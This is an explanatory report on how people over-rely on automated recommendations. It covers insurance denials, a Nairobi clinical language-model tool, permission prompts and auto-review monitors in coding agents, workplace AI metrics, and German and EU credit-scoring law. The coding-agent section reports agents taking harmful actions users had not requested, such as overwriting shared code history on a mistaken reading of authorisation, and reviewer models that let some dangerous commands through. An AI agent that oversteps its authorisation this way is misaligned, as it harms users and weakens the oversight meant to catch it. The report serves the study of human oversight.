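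The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", which appears to come from a claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if that claim is correct, it is little help in judging the denials nobody contested. Suppose NaviHealth issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 20 and win 18. The reversal rate is 90%, but the other 980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. The plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure they take from research on a different kind of health insurance.

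In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining two concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its members, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore prove that NaviHealth put case managers under heavy pressure to meet targets and still lose, if a physician made each decision to deny care.

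UnitedHealth argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors can deny coverage. A magistrate judge disagreed in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records going back to November 2017. The records cover care coordinators, the company's name for its case managers, and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. The court refused to order the release of every NaviHealth employee's disciplinary records. It also let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's source code, data and rules.

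The order decided only what evidence the plaintiffs could see. It expressly left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The records could help answer that question, and could be used to test the company's position that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth filed a motion to add a defence against the plaintiffs' new argument about the rates Medicare had approved for its plans (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). Nobody had yet given a deposition, which is sworn testimony before trial. The plaintiffs' request for class certification, which would let them represent other members, was not due for almost six months. The trial was more than eighteen months away, in 2028 at the earliest. UnitedHealth denies the allegations, and the court has not ruled on whether they are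 true.

### Batch denials at Cigna

Critics of another insurer, Cigna, describe a different kind of pressure. Its PxDx system checks whether a test or procedure is on a list that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to deny. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that doctors signed these denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputes the criticism, saying that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and reviews claims only after patients have been treated.

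If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors never opened the files that might have given them a reason to object, so they did not need a target to make them agree. That is close to what Wagner calls quasi-automation. NaviHealth's case managers had often spoken to the patient and the nursing home, and some were convinced that the estimate was wrong. More time for each case could change many decisions at Cigna, but it would make less difference to a case manager who already knows that a patient needs another week and will miss her target if the patient gets it.

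## A language model that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, also measured how often its staff heeded an automated system. Unlike NaviHealth, it seems to have used the results to coach and recognize staff, with no threat of dismissal. The system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to look for mistakes in a clinician's notes during the visit. Most of its users are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of study and a one-year internship. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

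### One visit with AI Consult

During a visit, the clinician fills in fields for the complaint, the examination, any tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the clinician moves out of one of these fields, the software sends the model the notes so far and a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

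| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing; a tick appears |
| Yellow | A moderate concern | Nothing; a bell appears, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | View and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing |

Njeri had diagnosed a cold in a four-month-old boy when a yellow signal appeared about his raised heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

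If the signal is red, the clinician can acknowledge it and leave her decision unchanged. If she changes the decision, the model reads the notes again and will probably return yellow or green. Ignoring a red signal therefore takes a click, while acting on it may mean asking more questions or ordering another test. By contrast, the Home Office's IPIC tool adds steps for officials who reject its advice. At Penda, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

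Penda also made the advice easier to follow by changing when it arrived. The developers first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward.

An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that use of that version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. The study warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help, but the automatic version checks their notes without being asked.

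### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the automatic version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to use it. After some resigned or moved on, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. The software also ran in the background for clinicians without the tool, with its signals hidden from them, so the researchers could see what it would have displayed.

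A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the paper's estimates of how many visits it took to prevent one error.

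| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they did not know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have obscured the difference between the groups than to have created it. But it makes the rates uncertain, including the 57% figure.

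A more serious problem is that the physicians judged the care from the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write better notes. By the end of the study, a typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always checked for a stiff neck, but now wrote it down, would seem to have become more thorough. Better notes cannot easily explain all of the apparent improvement, because the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

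Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' later behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

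OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. Employees of OpenAI and Penda wrote the paper. Random assignment and blind rating limited their ability to favour the tool, but did not prevent them from choosing a measure that would make it look better.

### What coaching added

Penda's managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last signal on at least one part of the visit was still red. At the start, this share was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the signals and for those who could not, so the clinicians who saw them were resolving hardly any more of the problems.

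The managers reviewed the signals, judged most of them good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues in each clinic gave weekly coaching. Training sessions covered real cases in which a red signal had led to better care. Managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers, and praised those who used the tool well. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

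The tool also seemed to prevent more errors after the campaign began. In February, it reduced treatment errors by 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%, though both results were compatible with no effect. From March, the reductions were 13% and 16%. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The reduction in testing errors, however, became slightly smaller.

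Managers were not solely responsible for the improvement, because engineers were improving the tool at about the same time. In February, responses often arrived too late to be useful, and red signals were not reliably visible. The engineers made the system faster and adjusted what triggered a signal. Coaches also persuaded clinicians to write their notes during the visit, so that advice would arrive before the patient went to collect any medicines. To separate the effect of coaching from that of the interface, Penda would have had to coach only a random half of the clinicians who had the finished tool.

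Clinicians may also have learned from the signals. The share of visits in which the model's first signal on at least one part was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but did not fall in the other group. This suggests that clinicians were avoiding some problems before the model flagged them, though they may partly have learned how to write notes that avoided red signals.

By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool had a left-in-red rate of zero, which is not necessarily a good result. The physicians on the panel found no significant error in 54% of the diagnoses left in red and 32% of the treatments. Some of those cases may have involved smaller problems, but a clinician who resolves every red signal is probably sometimes giving way when she was right.

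The rate also counts careful and careless refusals the same. One clinician complained about getting a red signal for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Leaving that signal unresolved would count against the clinician, much as a justified extension counted against NaviHealth's case managers. At Penda, however, the consequence was a lower ranking and perhaps a conversation with a coach.

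### A larger test of patient outcomes

The Gates Foundation funded a later randomised trial that followed patients more closely. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, according to ReachMD. They saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. A panel of Kenyan physicians, who again did not know which officers had used the tool, rated notes and treatment plans higher when officers had used it.

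The patients did not measurably benefit. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports 14-day treatment failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in failures, which does not match those rates and may come from a statistical adjustment. Neither result was statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because few patients in primary care have a serious outcome.

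The plans may also have looked better on paper than they were. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers saw a patient, wrote a plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

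Academic physicians who read only the records preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also gave mixed results. The model's advice led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and the workers did not detect significantly more illness.

The Nigerian health workers had different training from Penda's clinicians, and they may have been less careful because their plans never affected a patient's care. Still, the finding weakens the evidence from Nairobi, because both Penda studies relied on physicians who had not met the patients.

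### When the model is wrong

Staff at Penda filed 12 safety reports during the first study. Reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm, but the reports cover only problems that someone noticed. One report concerned a baby who died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. The clinician may never have seen the alerts.

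*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a panel's review of 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to request the model's help. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some may have matched what the clinician already planned, since clinicians left 62% of the notes unchanged. The panel also found benefits. In 118 records, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that the final version fully removed.

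Penda's staff had earlier reviewed 99 of that version's responses and found none harmful. If 7.8% of its responses were harmful, the chance of drawing 99 harmless ones would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, or the model's advice changed between the reviews.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested whether wrong advice sways doctors. Thirteen Spanish doctors talked to simulated patients while a diagnostic assistant listened. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 56% of cases if they could see it and 39% if they could not. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore have occurred anyway. The assistant's influence may explain the 17-point difference, but the difference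 was not statistically significant. Overall, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (75%) than without it (62%). One of the three authors works for the assistant's maker.

Penda could make the same comparison, because it stored the hidden signals for clinicians without the tool. Physicians could identify cases where the model was wrong, then check whether clinicians who saw its advice made the same mistake more often than those who did not. Korom and colleagues do not report this analysis.

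The experiment with 44 AI-trained doctors that Sánchez reviews gives clearer evidence of harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave one group correct ChatGPT advice on six written cases and gave the other group advice with errors inserted in three of them. The flawed advice lowered the average reasoning score by 14 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, scores on the other three fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

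Warning doctors that a model's advice may be wrong can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light that flagged possible mistakes in each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Penda's traffic light instead flags possible mistakes by the clinician.

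### When encouragement helps

Encouraging staff to follow a system makes sense if its advice is usually right and they can still easily refuse it. The evidence that the advice at Penda is usually right is favourable but not conclusive. In the later trial, experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, according to epocrates. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong. But advice can seem appropriate to an expert without improving the decision. In Nigeria, the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choice as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of its advice, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

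The second condition seems to have held. Even after weeks of coaching and comparison with their peers, clinicians left a red signal unresolved in a fifth of visits. They did not need a supervisor's permission to do so, unlike staff in Allegheny County, who needed it to leave a high-risk family alone. Social pressure may still have led some clinicians to accept advice they doubted, especially if they cared about their ranking.

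Penda could reduce that risk by reviewing a sample of unresolved red signals and praising clinicians who were right to refuse, as well as those who complied. This would matter even more if Penda ever set a target for the left-in-red rate. The model reads only the notes, so a clinician under pressure could clear a signal by recording an examination she had not done. Her rate would improve, and a physician who later read her notes might conclude that the patient had received better care.

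## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and repairs software at a developer's request. Two widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The developer checks the model's work, whereas at Penda a language model checks the clinician's decisions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login page. The agent reads the code and works out a change, but before it edits a file or runs a command, it can stop, display the exact action and wait for permission. The developer can refuse or approve the action, and with Codex she can also approve that type of action for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike officials who reject a recommendation from the Home Office's IPIC tool, she is not asked to give a reason for refusing. The main drawback of these prompts is that work stops until she answers.

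### From asking every time to never asking

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the official guide, describes several settings that differ in what the agent can do without asking:

| Setting | What happens without a prompt | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The agent reads files | Recommendation |
| Accept edits | It also changes files in the project folder | Default for file changes, recommendation for most other actions |
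| Auto | It does almost everything, but a second model blocks actions that look dangerous | Close to full automation |
| Bypass permissions | It does almost everything, without that check | Full automation |

In auto mode, actions are defaults that the developer can in theory veto by interrupting the agent, but a command may finish before she has read it.

A developer can change the permission mode during a task with a keyboard shortcut, unless her employer has locked it. In manual mode, many prompts also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A developer tired of prompts can therefore approve the current command and stop most later prompts with the same choice.

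Claude Code can also write a plan for the whole task and wait for approval before it edits anything. The developer can then review each edit, ask for a better plan, or let the agent carry out the plan in auto mode. In auto mode, one approval can cover hours of work.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it. The default on Enterprise plans is still manual mode.

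### What users approve and when they interrupt

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans they see. Plans are easier to judge than technical commands and come up far less often. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for an improvement, so the 39% doesn't show that they consider that many plans dangerous.

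The 97% covers only the prompts people still see. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

People also use full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. These figures predate the change of default, so automatic approval is probably more common now.

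Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

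Their reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mostly managing the work. They interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption is also a weaker safeguard than a permission prompt, because it may come after the damage. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

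### Good proposals, habit or fatigue

A 97% approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

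The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like the fatigue doctors develop after too many useless alerts, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the misses, because even early in a session the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Some may have approved commands they did not understand, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

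Developers working on their own code have more to lose and may be more careful. Anthropic therefore examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run its agent for longer.

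### Asking less often

OpenAI takes a similar approach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent prompts can make Codex less safe, because frustrated users approve commands they don't understand, write overly broad rules or turn the restrictions off. Their alternative lets the agent work freely inside a restricted area, called a sandbox, and has a second model review requests to act outside that area.

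An internal snapshot of 10,000 actions shows how few decisions this leaves for people:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox with the second model's approval | 713 |
| Rejected, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Rejected, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of 3. The second model approved 99% of the requests it reviewed, a higher share than Claude Code's users approved, but it rejected 90% of the dangerous actions in a test of overeager behaviour.

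Asking less often can let more overeager actions through, as Anthropic found when it tested an earlier version of auto mode. The first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 examples.

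In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For instance, a request to tidy up a piece of work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's shared history. Unlike the developer, the model has to infer what the request meant.

The strongest case against auto mode concerns people who actually read each prompt. For them, Anthropic concedes, the change is "arguably a regression". It still recommends reviewing the agent's actions manually during high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. This advice works only if developers recognise a high-stakes task before they start, and still review carefully after weeks of rarely being asked to. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that automatic review does not guarantee security.

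Fewer prompts would help more if people paid closer attention to the ones that remained. But the testers did poorly even early in their sessions, which suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. A prompt may also need to explain what could go wrong, so that the developer can tell it apart from the routine requests she is used to approving.

### Why employers count AI use

An employee's choice between careful review and automatic approval may also depend on what her manager measures. *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, says that managers at Amazon's cloud division can see how much each engineer uses AI tools. A person familiar with the matter said that AI use does not count in performance reviews but that managers consider it for promotions. Google began to include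 AI use in some engineers' reviews in 2026, at their managers' discretion.

Employers have several reasons to require staff to use AI. In IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026), a security executive said that employers want value from the licences they pay for. Another executive said that mandates encourage employees to use approved tools, which matters for security because staff otherwise find their own. Companies that sell AI also find it harder to convince customers if their own staff don't use it.

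Some workers object to the loss of choice. A software engineer told The Irish Times that "it should be up to people like me" to decide which tool is best (*Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more*, 2026). Another engineer said the campaign to use AI at his workplace had led to AI errors that took a long time to fix.

Measuring developers' AI use can also encourage waste. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that some developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately used up tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to improve their figures. An agent uses many tokens when it runs unattended, but none while a developer spends ten minutes reading its proposals. A token target therefore gives her a reason to choose automatic approval, even if her employer never mentions it.

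Several companies have since changed course. Amazon took its internal leader boards offline after the *Financial Times* reported that staff were automating unnecessary tasks to climb them, and a senior executive told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." But Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Amazon kept AI metrics in its revised guidelines for software engineers that October.

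Meta told engineers in September 2026 that it would not judge their impact by token counts or AI adoption dashboards, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*. Meta says it has always evaluated people on their contributions. The Chinese news report *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* says managers should consider the quality of the work, its speed and the difficulty of the problem. This removes the reason to waste tokens, but because speed still counts, an engineer who reviews her agent's work slowly could still look less productive.

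### What targets do to checking

The best evidence on targets for AI use comes from outside software development. In *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 office staff to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

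The rule got people to try the tool. In the month before the rule, 14.8% had used it, and another 31.2% used it for the first time in the month after. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

The company later halved the target, and its branches adopted the change at different times. Gong and colleagues compared the branches and estimated that the lower target reduced queries by 30%, with repeated or off-task queries making up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%, perhaps because staff spent less time meeting the quota. The study did not examine whether employees checked the assistant's answers, so it is not evidence that a usage target makes people less careful.

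Evidence about how developers check AI output comes mainly from their own reports. Besides answering permission prompts, developers review finished changes, often a colleague's, before adding them to the shared code. Agents can produce these changes faster than people can read them. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), developers said they spent more effort reviewing AI output, and one said that reviewing sometimes took longer than writing the code would have. Their employers also expected AI to speed up output, which added to the pressure.

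*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined interviews with a survey and found that developers felt pressure to review code faster than before. One said that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes, but time for code review is "not factored into anything". Interviewees warned that this pressure could lead to shallow or missed reviews. They also complained that some developers submitted AI-generated code without taking responsibility for it, leaving reviewers to work out what the code was for.

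These accounts make it plausible that output targets weaken review, but they don't measure how many errors get through as a result. A company could test this by introducing a target in some teams before others and comparing how many faults reviewers missed. The medical-device company staggered a change in this way by accident when it lowered its target.

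## When the law treats a score as a decision

A bank employee who rejects every applicant with a low credit score is formally in charge of the decision, much like a developer who approves every prompt. European law gives people extra rights when a decision about them is fully automated, so courts have had to work out whether a decision made this way counts as fully automated. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that tells banks and landlords how creditworthy people are.

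### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA calculates a score by grouping a person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave alike. A lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to say which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

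OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA in 2020. OQ then appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, such as letting the person contest the decision and have a human review it. The GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

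OQ risked losing these rights because two companies had divided the work between them:

| | SCHUFA | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | Calculated the score automatically | Refused the loan |
| Why Article 22 might not apply | It made no decision about the loan | An employee may have made the decision |
| Could it explain the score? | Yes | Generally not |

The CJEU wanted to close this gap, because if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the lender usually could not. The court therefore applied Article 22 to the score instead of the lender's decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The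 CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Under this reasoning, the bank employee's involvement matters only if she often lends to people with low scores, because it cannot make SCHUFA's calculation any less automated. Eerste Kamer (2025), a document from the upper house of the Dutch parliament, likewise interprets the ruling as covering cases in which a human makes the final decision.

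Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's finding about banks. That finding is close to an agreement rate, a measure of how often banks' decisions match the score, and the rate can be high even if banks aren't following the score. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because those applicants also have low incomes and large debts. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, notes that the judgment leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

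### What a rejected customer has to prove

German courts soon disagreed about how to prove a score's influence. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed that a company that pays for scores is decisively influenced by them, unless someone proves otherwise. Paying for a score is good evidence that a company uses it, but the score might be one factor among ten.

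Two appeal courts have set stricter requirements. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that a score does not count as an automated decision merely because it could influence a later decision. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) requires an automated decision to take legal effect directly, without a third party stepping in and taking responsibility. If any decision by a bank employee counts as stepping in, this requirement would reopen the gap that the CJEU tried to close.

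Four people asked SCHUFA in 2023 to explain their scores, and an appeal court in Dresden ordered it to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, overturned those orders on 21 October 2026 because the Dresden judges had not checked whether the scores had significantly affected the four, according to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Claimants must show this effect themselves, but they only need to show that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive.

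*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), an article on a German advice site, explains that SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA welcomed the judgment, but that the court also found SCHUFA's 2023 explanations inadequate.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig compares the presumption to lightning and thunder. She welcomes it because banks and SCHUFA used to send rejected customers back and forth, and no customer could see a bank's internal records. Timing is weak evidence that a score caused a refusal, since lenders routinely request scores for applicants they would have refused anyway. But the presumption makes sense as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. Its main difficulty is that the bank holds the best evidence, so SCHUFA would need help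 from the bank, its own customer, to rebut the claim.

Hubrig objects to the other half of the judgment, which lets people learn how SCHUFA weighs its criteria only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She fears that insurers and tenant-screening companies will use the same argument to keep their own scoring secret.

### Germany's new scoring law

A new section 37a of Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026. The Bundestag had passed it that April as part of a consumer credit law, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). It replaces an older section that regulated how companies used a score but not how agencies produced one, which was why the Wiesbaden court had doubted that the older section could authorise SCHUFA's scoring.

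The new section uses the exception in Article 22 for decisions that a law authorises. Its text appears in the Deutscher Bundestag's committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Agencies may produce scores if they leave out certain data, including a person's age, sex, name, address, social media activity and bank transactions. They may not score children. Anyone can ask an agency which data and criteria it used, which of them influenced the score most, how meaningful the score is and who received it.

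Reuters reports that people can request this explanation without first suffering a disadvantage, but Hubrig expects the new rules to keep the federal court's threshold. Courts have not yet settled the point, though the text of the new rules seems to support Reuters, because it requires an explanation on request and does not mention a refused contract.

They will also have to decide how detailed an explanation must be. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that an explanation must set out the procedure and principles clearly and accessibly, but did not list what it had to include, according to a document in the German parliament's Lobbyregister. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court then rejected the Hesse commissioner's view that SCHUFA had disclosed enough. A complex formula is not enough on its own. Telling applicants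 how different data would have changed their score may help more.

Section 37a also gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide. It does not specify how much time or freedom that human needs. A bank could therefore comply by sending the case to an employee who almost always follows the score.

### The AI Act, Britain and California

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decisions people make with it. It imposes extra duties on systems built for listed high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. A system built for one of these uses can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". For example, it might perform a narrow procedural task, or a preparatory one that a human then builds on.

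SCHUFA could also describe its score as preparatory, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them or predict things about them. The CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling. Nobody therefore needs to measure how strongly a lender relies on a credit score to decide whether the Act's exemption applies.

Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The duties do not directly forbid managers from rewarding employees for agreeing with the system.

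The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The test of human involvement could matter for the complaint about IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool.

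California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A company avoids the rules on automated decisions if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Companies that already use such technology for important decisions, including those about jobs and housing, must comply from 1 January 2027.

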